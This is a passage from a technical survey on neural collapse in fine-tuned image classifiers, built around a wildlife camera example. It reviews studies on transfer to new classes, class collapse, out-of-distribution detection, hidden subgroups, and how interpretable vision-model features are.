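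*BioCLIP 2* (2025) provides some large-scale evidence from a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, differences within a species survived in directions at right angles to the differences between species, much like the height in the four-point example. But the training was contrastive, so the text of each name supplied the target for its class, and those targets already reflected the biological hierarchy. An ordinary classifier learns its class weights freely and might not keep as much of the variation within a class.

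The wildlife group could run the missing experiment on its own pictures. It would merge two species under one label, fine-tune the model, and train a linear probe to tell the species apart on held-out pictures. It would then repeat the probe on the original model for comparison. Choosing species that look alike would make the test harder.

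## Tests on new classes, unfamiliar inputs and hidden subgroups

A probe for merged species tests one distinction that the wildlife group already knows about. The group may also want to use its fine-tuned model for tasks it didn't plan for, such as learning a new species from a few pictures, detecting pictures of things absent from its training data, or finding groups of deer that nobody labelled. The tight clusters produced by collapse can make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect but new species harder to learn, so a good result on one test is weak evidence about the others.

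### Learning new classes from a few examples

A common way to reuse a classifier is to freeze its representations and train a new last layer on a few labelled examples of new classes. Galanti and colleagues argue that neural collapse helps explain why this works so well. With enough training images per class, a low CDNV on those images implies a low CDNV on new images of the same classes. If there are also many training classes, and the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes, CDNV should be low for the new classes too. (The proof treats each class as one data point, so 60 training classes are a sample of size 60. It also needs the class means to stay apart.) A low CDNV then makes a few examples enough. For $k$ new classes with $n$ examples each, the expected error of a nearest-mean classifier is at most

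$$16\,(k-1)\left(1+\frac1n\right)\text{CDNV}.$$

This bound is loose. With five classes and five examples of each, random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, and the bound falls below 80% only when CDNV is below about 0.01. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) warns that an upper bound on transfer error can be very large even when the error is small.

The wildlife group's three species are a very small sample of animals, so the theorem guarantees little about how the model would represent a lynx. The experiments are more informative. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and tested them on random sets of five new ones. Networks trained on more classes had a lower CDNV on the new classes and classified them more accurately, but their CDNV on the training classes tended to be higher because the task was harder. So the networks with the tightest training clusters,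 those trained on few classes, had the loosest clusters on new classes. CDNV also stayed well above its training-class value on new classes, except for handwritten characters.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept the training classes fixed and changed the loss. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks for each, and then trained linear probes on eight other image datasets. They measured class separation as

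$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all pairs. It is 1 when every class lies in a single direction. The table shows four of the losses, with results on a dataset of car models.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Cars, full fine-tuning |
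|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, and cosine softmax scores each class by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the representation. Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93. Probe accuracy fell less for broad categories than for fine ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 92.4% with ordinary cross-entropy to 82.2% with squared error.

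The losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of cosine softmax. Over part of the range, class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and probe accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%. Networks that perform equally well on the task they were trained for can therefore differ greatly in how useful their representations are for another task.

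High separation did help when the probe had to relearn the original ImageNet classes from 40,000 images. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that highly separated representations are overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Slightly higher separation also helped on the pet-breed dataset, an exception that fits this explanation because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

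Hui and colleagues found a similar pattern within training runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where checkpoints with more collapse on the training set transferred worse. Galanti and colleagues got their best results on new classes by taking a network from the first 60 epochs, to avoid later overfitting to the training classes.

These findings are compatible because transfer requires the *new* classes to be tight relative to the distances between them, and tightening the *training* classes doesn't guarantee this. A model that has pulled all deer into one tight cluster may have no usable difference between roe deer and red deer.

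The last column of the table shows that the damage was limited, since the choice of the original loss made almost no difference after full fine-tuning on the cars. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses changed the representations mainly in the last third of the network. Full fine-tuning changes those layers substantially anyway, and the earlier layers still had the features the new task needed.

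### Class collapse in supervised contrastive learning

Supervised contrastive learning pulls the members of a class together directly, while cross-entropy does so only indirectly. The contrastive loss rewards the network for giving similar representations to images with the same label and different representations to images with different labels. Unsupervised contrastive learning pulls together only altered copies of the same image. Researchers call it *class collapse* when all members of a class get the same representation, which makes its subclasses indistinguishable.

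The usual test is *coarse-to-fine transfer*. Researchers train a network on broad labels, freeze it, and train a linear probe to recognise the subclasses. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) report the following accuracies in *Perfectly Balanced*.

| Dataset and broad labels | Supervised contrastive | Unsupervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 51.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses | 56.1% | 60.5% |
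| MNIST, digits below 5 or not | 95.4% | 98.4% |

In all three cases, a representation that encoded only the broad label would give an accuracy of about 20% at best. The supervised networks did much better, so their classes had not collapsed completely, but the labels still made the subclasses harder to read. The drop in accuracy was largest for animals and vehicles, and small for digits. This fits the earlier evidence that similar subclasses are most at risk, because the digits from 0 to 4 share no shape that a network could use to recognise them all. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gap between the two CIFAR datasets to collapse being easier with only two broad classes.

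They also prove that the coarse-to-fine error of a collapsed network approaches 100% as the data grows. This result is less severe than it sounds, because their measure counts an answer as correct only if the right subclass gets at least $\gamma$ times the probability of the wrong one, with $\gamma$ above 1. When $\gamma$ is 2, a classifier that always gives the right subclass 51% and the wrong one 49% has an error of 100%.

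Chen and colleagues show that adding a loss term to push members of the same class apart isn't enough to keep its subclasses distinct. If the network is flexible enough to put any image anywhere, swapping the positions of a fawn and a stag leaves the loss unchanged, since both are deer. The deer cluster can therefore be wide and still mix fawns and stags at random. In their experiments, removing data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) lowered coarse-to-fine accuracy by 35.4 points. Their bound on the error grows with the spread within each subclass divided by the spread of the whole class.

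Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, found that a network can learn to distinguish subclasses and then lose that ability as training continues. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 with the supervised contrastive loss and tested a linear probe on the 100 original classes. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses kept rising. Probe accuracy ended at 26.1%, not far above the 20% achievable by knowing only the superclass. Adding an unsupervised contrastive term to the loss raised it to 41.4%.

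Their theory explains how a network can collapse on its training images but not on new ones. Suppose a linear model represents dogs and cats, and some of each are fluffy. When there are many more input dimensions than images, each training image has its own random noise, and the model's weights can use that noise to cancel the image's fluffiness. All the training dogs then get the same representation. A new dog has different noise, so its fluffiness isn't canceled and a probe can detect it. This solution needs larger weights than one that leaves fluffiness out. Xue and colleagues prove that the solution with the smallest weights leaves it out entirely or almost entirely, so the subclasses merge on new images too. They suspect, but don't prove, that gradient descent tends to find such simple solutions.

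Chen and colleagues measured 56.1% on the same superclasses, more than twice the final accuracy that Xue and colleagues found. They used a different training recipe that included cross-entropy alongside the contrastive loss. The amount of collapse therefore depends heavily on settings that the term "supervised contrastive learning" doesn't specify. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive guidelines for one of these settings, the balance between the supervised and unsupervised terms, in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*.

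These results are better evidence of a possible risk from ordinary fine-tuning than of its usual effect. Plain cross-entropy separated the classes least of the nine losses that Kornblith and colleagues compared, and it gave the best probe accuracy on most of the new tasks.

### Low variance only where it helps

If tight training clusters can hurt transfer, it seems odd that Galanti and colleagues explain good transfer by collapse. The directional CDNV of Luthra and colleagues resolves most of the tension, because it counts only variance along the line between two class means. With known class means and equal variances, their bound on the error of a nearest-mean classifier for two classes is

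$$\frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V},$$

where $\tilde V$ is the directional CDNV. No bound that uses only means and variances can replace the 4 with a smaller number.

In the earlier four-point example, species is on the horizontal axis, and day and night are at heights $\pm0.1$. If we add random vertical noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the directional CDNV for day against night is $0.0004/0.04=0.01$, and the error is at most 3.8%. If training then shrinks the heights to $\pm0.01$ but leaves the noise unchanged, the directional CDNV rises to 1, the bound becomes useless, and with Gaussian noise about 31% of the pictures end up on the wrong side.

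Meanwhile, the ordinary CDNV for deer against fox falls from 0.0026 to about 0.0001, although the species were perfectly separated from the start. (If training shrank the noise by the same factor as the heights, a probe on this layer would lose nothing.)

Luthra and colleagues also prove that different tasks need different directions. For example, if species and time of day are independent and balanced in the pictures, and directional CDNV is low for both, the line from deer to fox must be nearly perpendicular to the line from day to night. Otherwise, changing from day to night would shift the representations of deer along the deer-fox line, adding to the variance in that direction. In an experiment with synthetic images that varied in colour, background, shape and size, the directions for these properties overlapped considerably before training and became almost perpendicular during self-supervised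 training.

One representation can therefore serve many tasks, as long as each has its own direction. Variation along all the other directions counts as within-class variance for the species labels. Supervised training can safely reduce variance along the species direction, but reducing it elsewhere may harm other tasks. The class separation that Kornblith and colleagues measured doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of reduction, but the fall in probe accuracy suggests that much of the lost variation lay outside the directions that the ImageNet classes needed. The direct evidence for perpendicular directions comes from self-supervised networks, and fine-tuned classifiers may not organise their remaining variation as neatly.

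### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Suppose a raccoon walks past the trail camera. The classifier has no such label and will call it a deer, a fox or a badger. An *out-of-distribution detector* tries to flag such pictures. Many detectors compute a score from the trained network and flag a picture if its score falls below a threshold. A common choice is the energy score,

$$S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k(x)},$$

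where $z_k(x)$ is the network's score for class $k$. It is close to the largest class score when one class clearly leads.

Collapse makes it easier for such a detector to separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Suppose the three class means form a simplex and the weights line up with them, so that a typical deer picture gets the scores 10, −5 and −5 and an energy score of 10. An unfamiliar picture at the centre of the simplex gets three zeros and an energy score of 1.1, and one halfway between the centre and the deer mean gets an energy score of 5. If all the familiar pictures lie close to their class means, their energy scores are all near 10, and the group can set the threshold at 9 and flag both unfamiliar pictures. If the classes are loose and 5% of familiar pictures have energy scores below 4, a threshold that accepts the other 95% has to be around 4, and the detector misses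 the halfway picture.

A tight cluster doesn't help if an unfamiliar input falls inside it. The raccoon's striped face may place it among the badgers, with a score of 10.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) built networks with a loose layer, the output of the encoder, and a tight layer, the output of a projector. An extra term in the loss keeps the encoder's representations apart. The projector consists of two further layers whose weights they fixed to a simplex arrangement. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested both the loose and tight layers on eight other datasets. Transfer error is the error of a probe trained to classify the new datasets. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

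| Network | Layer | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In every network, the tighter layer detected unfamiliar images better but transferred worse. Across the layers of a VGG17, NC1 correlated positively with detection error (0.77) and negatively with transfer error (−0.60). Detection was still poor at the tighter layer, where the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny accepted 83% of unfamiliar images.

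The comparison doesn't isolate collapse, because the projector also comes later in the network, has frozen weights and rescales its output to a fixed length. Other results in the same study show that NC1 can't be the whole explanation. A ViT-Tiny without these additions had an NC1 of 2.47, slightly tighter than the projector's, but its transfer error was 52.7% and its detection error 90.2%, almost the same as the loose encoder's. In VGG17, using a projector with one layer instead of two lowered NC1 to 0.375 but raised detection error from 65.1% to 87.4%. Harun and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, so the trade-off may look different in an ordinary fine-tuned model.

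Even a good detector doesn't identify what is odd about a picture. A raccoon, a hiker and a wet leaf on the lens could all get an energy score of 5, and the group would see three identical warnings. When the classifier's weights line up with the class means, the energy score depends only on where a picture lies along the class-mean directions (two for three species). It doesn't reflect differences between the raccoon and the hiker in any other direction.

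To describe what is odd about an input, the group needs a representation that distinguishes unfamiliar things from each other. The transfer test roughly measures this, because its probe has to separate classes that the network never had labels for. The projector was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse on the transfer test. Success at detection is therefore weak support for the concept reading, since it shows that the network sharply separates familiar inputs from the rest, but not that it has useful features for anything else.

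### Finding groups inside a class

A hidden subgroup is part of a labeled training class, unlike a new class, and the network has usually seen examples of it, unlike an unfamiliar input. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays that did much worse on patients without a chest drain. The drain is a common treatment, so the model did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

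Their method, called George, looks for such groups without subgroup labels:

1. Train a classifier on the ordinary class labels.
2. Take the representations from the layer before the output, reduce their dimensions, and cluster each class separately.
3. Train a new classifier that minimises the loss on whichever cluster currently has the highest loss.

In one of the datasets, skin lesions are labelled benign or malignant. Some of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, and the trained network represented these images as a separate group even though the labels did not record the patches. Across four image tasks, the method reduced the average error on the worst subgroup by 22%, compared with 51% for training with the true subgroup labels.

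How well clustering recovers the subgroups varies a lot between datasets. Chen and colleagues found that the same clustering method had an $F_1$ score of 74.0% on skin lesions, 56.3% on Waterbirds and 24.2% on CelebA. A network trained with the supervised contrastive loss scored 92.5% on the skin lesions, so a loss that favours class collapse can still leave an obvious group easy to find.

Sohoni and colleagues first tried standard clustering methods such as k-means, which often missed small groups even when they were well separated. Their final version therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. It chooses the number of clusters automatically with the silhouette score, a measure of cluster separation. Users don't need to know how many subgroups there are, but they have to accept the silhouette score as the criterion for what counts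 as a group.

If two subclasses have exactly the same distribution of representations, no method that uses only the representations, including clustering, can separate them. Sohoni and colleagues point out that the classifier must then be equally accurate on both. Conversely, a large gap in accuracy means that the two groups lie differently relative to the decision boundary, and so must be separable to some degree. This is reassuring for someone looking for groups on which the classifier does poorly, but less so for someone looking for unanticipated features, because many interesting groups do not differ in accuracy.

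### Features that the classifier underuses

A network can also represent a feature well but give it too little weight. In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water, with only 240 exceptions among 4,795 training pictures. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of this data, and it was 73.8% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. When they tested the same network on birds against a plain grey background, the worst accuracy was 93.7%. When they trained on a version with no exceptions, the two accuracies were 38.4% and 94%.

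The fine-tuned network therefore still represented the birds well, but its last layer relied too much on the background. The remedy is to freeze the representations and retrain only the last layer on a small held-out set in which all combinations of bird and background are equally common. When this works, the representations must already have contained the information needed to identify the birds, because a new last layer can only reweight what is in them.

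Hill and colleagues investigated why last-layer retraining works even when the held-out set isn't deliberately balanced. They ruled out their hypothesis about neural collapse and found that the gains came mainly from a held-out set that happened to be better balanced than the training set. When the two sets had the same balance, retraining gave no improvement. One variant, automatic feature reweighting, needs no group labels because it gives more weight to held-out examples that the original classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. They found that this variant works by implicitly balancing the groups.

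The bird features could have come from pretraining, in which case Waterbirds shows only that fine-tuning preserved them. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on the worst group of mismatched images. A probe could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed clothes or other digits. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, the probe could do this only if the training data contained some mismatched images.

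This is good evidence against the strongest form of the erasure reading, that training removes everything the classifier doesn't rely on. But the bird, the background and both halves of the two-part images all predict the label in the training data, so training on the labels encouraged the network to represent them all. These experiments provide much less evidence about properties unrelated to the label, such as which way the bird is facing.

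### A case that these methods would miss

Each method needs to know something in advance, and this determines what it can find.

| Method | Needed in advance | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for new classes | Labelled examples of each class | Anything that nobody thought to label |
| Energy score | Familiar pictures to set the threshold | Odd pictures that score like a known class |
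| Clustering within classes | Class labels and a rule for choosing the number of clusters | Small or overlapping groups |
| Last-layer retraining with balanced groups | Group labels on the held-out set | Features outside the chosen groups |
| Automatic feature reweighting | Class labels and a held-out set | Features that don't cause errors |

Suppose that 20 of the wildlife group's 1,000 deer have mange, a skin disease, and that nobody in the group knows about it. In the fine-tuned representation, mange shifts a deer by 0.1 in a direction of its own. Day and night again lie at heights $\pm0.1$, and every direction has random variation with a standard deviation of 0.02. A probe along the mange direction, with a cut-off halfway along the shift, would misclassify only about 0.6% of the deer. Mange is therefore easy to read from the representation, but the group has no reason to train the probe.

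The energy score won't detect the sick deer, because mange shifts their representations at right angles to the class means and leaves their class scores unchanged. Last-layer retraining with balanced groups would require disease labels. Automatic feature reweighting would not give these deer extra weight, because the classifier correctly and confidently classifies them as deer.

K-means fails for a reason that is easy to calculate. It chooses clusters that reduce the average squared distance to the cluster means as much as possible. Splitting the deer by time of day reduces it by 0.01. Separating the sick deer reduces it by

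$$0.02\times0.98\times0.1^2\approx0.0002.$$

If the random variation is Gaussian, splitting the data in half along any one direction reduces the variation by $0.02^2\times2/\pi\approx0.00025$. So k-means finds day and night first, and if the group asks for a third cluster, an arbitrary split through the noise reduces the variation within clusters more than isolating the sick deer does.

George's extra clusters might isolate them, but its last step concentrates on high-loss clusters, and this cluster has a low loss. The group would therefore learn about the mange only if somebody looked through the pictures in each cluster and recognised it.

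So far, the search has failed, but fine-tuning has erased nothing. If longer training shrank the shift from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the random variation, the same halfway cut-off would misclassify about 40% of the deer, and the extra clusters would be unlikely to help either. The group would do better to cluster the pretrained model's representations as well. Sohoni and colleagues found that clustering with representations from a separate, broadly pretrained image model could substantially improve accuracy on the worst subgroup, sometimes nearly to the level they reached with the true subgroup labels.

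## Human and concept-based measurements of interpretability

To learn about the mange, someone in the wildlife group would have to look at a set of pictures and recognise what they share. Colin and colleagues measured how well people do this for the latents of six vision transformers. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that training on labels makes features easier to understand. Two of the models, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on class labels. The other four are *foundation models*, meant for general use, and are the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained by self-supervision, and CLIP and SigLIP by matching images to text.

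Colin and colleagues trained an SAE on each model. To choose comparable latents, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad groups of ImageNet classes and picked the three latents that contributed most to predicting each photograph's class. For each latent, participants saw nine example images with heat maps, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it.

In the clicking task, participants predict where the latent will be active in a new image. Suppose a click lands on a pixel at percentile $p$ of that image's heat map, and the average activation lies at percentile $p_\mu$. The score is

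$$s=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12+\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so a click on the most active pixel scores 1 and a click on a pixel of average activation scores 0.5.

The describing task used CLIP to score how well each description fitted crops of the nine images, and a sentence encoder to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent were. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks. The table shows each model's median scores, with clicks out of 100.

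| Model | Trained on | Clicking | Fit of description | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

ViT-B beat every foundation model on all three measures. Fit scores fall in a narrow range, so the differences in fit look tiny. Even descriptions paired with images from the wrong latent average 0.19. ViT-B kept its lead in fit when Colin and colleagues replaced CLIP with six other scoring models, and when they scored whole images instead of crops.

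The clicking result is more fragile. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heat maps from a second method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The agreement score is probably the better evidence, since it is calculated without heat maps and both supervised models lead on it.

### From six models to fine-tuning

The study compares different models, whereas the wildlife group wants to know how fine-tuning changes a single model. The six models differ in training data, training method and use of labels. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that interpretability varies strongly between common pretrained models, and that settings such as dropout and sparsity penalties also affect it. DINOv3 scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on clicking, although neither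 was trained with labels. Colin and colleagues link this to DINOv3's training objective, which explicitly promotes local features.

It also isn't clear how the supervised models were trained. Colin and colleagues say only that the models come from timm, a public library of vision models. The library has several versions of ViT-B, including some trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and others pretrained on about 21,000 classes and then fine-tuned on the 1,000. Both kinds were trained with labels from the start, so neither shows what labels add to a self-supervised model.

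The choice of latents may favour the supervised models. A model trained on ImageNet's classes is likely to predict them using objects and parts that people have words for. CLIP might have equally clear latents for things that ImageNet's labels don't cover, and the selection would leave them out. An earlier version of Colin and colleagues' study lists bias from selecting decision-relevant features among its limitations.

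The choice of vectors matters most for the question of collapse. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each. The classifier usually reads a separate vector that summarises the image, and the theory predicts collapse in that summary vector. Colin and colleagues trained their SAEs on the patch vectors instead. A latent can only have a location if the patches of an image differ, so nobody could do the clicking task on a model whose patch vectors had all collapsed to one point per class. ViT-B's score of 86 is therefore evidence that its patch vectors still vary a lot. The score supports the idea that training on labels produces nameable features, but it doesn't show whether tight clusters are easier to understand than loose ones.

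### Focal activations and coarse similarity

Colin and colleagues also looked for properties that predict a model's scores. Accuracy on ImageNet did not: the correlations were negative and not significant. One property that did was *locality*, or how strongly a latent's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. For a heat map $x$ with $n$ pixels, they measured it as

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

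which is 0 for a uniform heat map and 1 when a single pixel has all the activation. Its correlation was 0.91 with clicking, 0.99 with fit and 0.82 with agreement. The other was agreement with people about coarse similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Its correlations were 0.84 to 0.85 on one dataset, and 0.6 to 0.71 on another, where they were not significant. Agreement about fine similarity, such as between two species of butterfly, predicted nothing.

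Six models are very few for this analysis, especially as Colin and colleagues tested eleven properties against three scores. They call their correlations rank correlations, but some are 0.91 or 0.99, which is impossible for six models without ties. The four highest possible values are 0.83, 0.89, 0.94 and 1. The reported values are probably ordinary correlations, which a single unusual model can change a great deal. For coarse similarity, the possible rank correlation nearest to the reported values is 0.83, which would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance level.

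Although locality comes from the same heat maps that participants saw, random clicks would tend to get a lower clicking score on focal latents, not a higher one. Their expected score is $0.75-p_\mu/2$, which is 0.5 if the average activation lies at the median but only 0.35 if it lies at the 80th percentile, as it might for a focal latent.

The earlier *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it found no meaningful relation between how localised a unit's activation is and how well people understood the unit. However, its participants chose which of two images activated the unit, and this task has a flaw. When Colin and colleagues replaced the helpful example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants were still right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, apparently by ruling out the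 wrong image.

Using coarse similarity to predict interpretability makes it harder to argue that collapse helps. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes the usual measure, which is how often a model agrees with people about the odd one out of three images. The model picks the image outside the most similar pair. In a classifier that has collapsed to a perfect simplex, images from the same class have identical representations, so if two of the three share a class, the model picks the third. If all three come from different classes, their representations are equally far apart, so the model can only guess and will agree with people a third of the time.

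*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) reports scores that resemble this pattern. When two images shared a class, supervised classifiers did almost as well as human consistency allows. On coarse comparisons, models agreed with people between 35% (ViT-L) and 57% (DINOv2) of the time, while people agreed with each other 62% of the time. ViT-L, which its plain name suggests is a supervised classifier, was barely better than guessing.

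I would therefore expect further collapse to weaken the coarse similarity that was associated with interpretable features. ViT-B's features may be easy to name because it learned categories from labels and training stopped before the distances between those categories evened out. But DINOv2 had the best coarse agreement in this comparison and the worst clicking score in Colin and colleagues' study, which is another reason to be cautious about the predictor.

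Fine-tuning on a different kind of label can restore coarse similarity. ViT-L went from the lowest score to the highest, 69%, after fine-tuning on a dataset designed to teach human-like similarity judgments.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

Before SAEs, researchers compared single neurons with lists of concepts. The best-known method began with *Network Dissection* (2017), and Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give a fuller account. They assembled images in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit (one channel of a convolutional layer), they found the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with the regions marked for each concept:

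$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in either region}}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts with a detector. The threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Still, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

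Zhou and colleagues compared supervised networks with twelve self-supervised ones, nearly all with the same architecture. A network trained on scene labels had the most detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and one trained to colour in grey images had almost no colour detectors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever concepts the task requires. Their comparison supports the concept reading and is better controlled than the one between the six transformers, but the self-supervised methods of 2017 were much weaker than DINOv3.

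They also showed that a concept score can change while the information stays the same. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, which mixes the units but preserves every distance between representations, and the number of detectors fell by 80%. When they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. NC1 and CDNV don't change under rotation either, so two networks can have equally tight clusters and very different concept scores.

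SAEs search for meaningful directions at any orientation, so they should be less dependent on the axes. In a blind comparison, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found SAE latents consistently more interpretable than neurons.

### One network before and after

Zhou and colleagues also compared networks before and after fine-tuning. They took a network trained on ImageNet's objects and fine-tuned it on scenes, then did the reverse with a second network. In the last convolutional layer, 54% of units kept their concept in the first network and 53% in the second. One unit changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Most of the 117 units that changed in the first network moved to a concept with a similar shape, texture or colour, and only 13 moved to a similar type of object.

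The number of different object detectors depended on the new labels. It dipped and then rose when the network moved from objects to scenes, and slowly fell when the network moved from scenes to objects. Recognising a kitchen or a pasture requires detecting many kinds of object, so scene labels encourage more detectors. Three species labels require few, so the number might fall in the wildlife group's network. But losing a detector wouldn't prove that the information had gone, since the rotated network lost most of its detectors without losing any information.

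*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found smaller changes in CLIP. It compared weight matrices in the model's attention layers before and after both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The main directions of the matrices hardly moved, and most of the directions in which the weights changed matched the new task. After fine-tuning on flower species, for example, the change involved concepts such as "alpine flowers". This looks more like a small addition to an existing set of concepts than a replacement of it. But these are changes in weights, and small changes in many layers could still add up to a large change in the spread of the final representations.

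*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the two-image task by using a model of image similarity to make the choice. The model's scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's. The paper also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of supervised training on ImageNet, starting from random weights. The network's average interpretability score jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined while accuracy kept rising. Across 835 models, more accurate classifiers also tended to have less interpretable units.

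Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones that are harder to describe. So more training on the same labels doesn't steadily make units easier to understand. The study doesn't measure collapse, so collapse may have nothing to do with the decline. The automated task may also have the same flaw as the human one.

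### Redundant prototypes

Some classifiers have explanations built in. A *part-prototype network* learns several vectors, called prototypes, for each class and compares them with the representations of small regions of the image. It might classify a bird by matching one region to a stored picture of a head and another to a stored picture of a wing. Several prototypes often match the same region, so the user sees the same evidence several times.

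In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute redundant prototypes to neural collapse. If every region of every cardinal has the same representation $\mu_c$, then the best position for each cardinal prototype is also $\mu_c$, so ten prototypes are no better than one. To prevent this, they force the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to each other. They also add penalties that make each prototype respond to its own small region, and let training switch off prototypes that a class doesn't need.

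On photographs of 200 bird species, this network was 88.4% accurate, compared with 84.0% for the original prototype network. Removing the right-angle constraint lowered accuracy to 85.2% and lowered a score for how consistently prototypes mark the same parts from 76.8 to 65.0. In a study, 50 participants rated this network's explanations above those of two older networks for showing distinct parts, giving enough evidence and leaving out clutter.

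The results show that the remedy works, but they are weaker evidence for the diagnosis because the experiments measure accuracy and explanation quality, not within-class variance. Neural collapse also normally concerns one vector per image. If that vector is an average over regions, it can be the same for every cardinal even when the vectors for heads and wings differ.

The remedy could not work on fully collapsed regions. If every region had the representation $\mu_c$, each prototype would respond equally to all of them, whatever its angle to the other prototypes, and none could pick out the head. The networks that Jia and colleagues trained must have kept some differences between regions, perhaps because of the added penalties. A simpler explanation for redundant prototypes is that one region, such as a distinctive head, is the most useful for classification, so training moves every prototype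 towards it.

### Agreement between separately trained networks

If two networks trained from different random weights arrive at the same representation, that representation might reflect something real about the images. Wang and Palmer (2023), in *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning with the information bottleneck*, suggest that such networks may be especially interpretable. They trained pairs of ResNet-50s with the supervised contrastive loss and compared them by canonical correlation analysis. This method finds one direction in each representation so that the images' projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

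Wang and Palmer averaged the $K$ highest correlations, where $K$ is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this average improved little before collapse set in and rose clearly afterwards. So collapsed networks agree better, up to a linear map.

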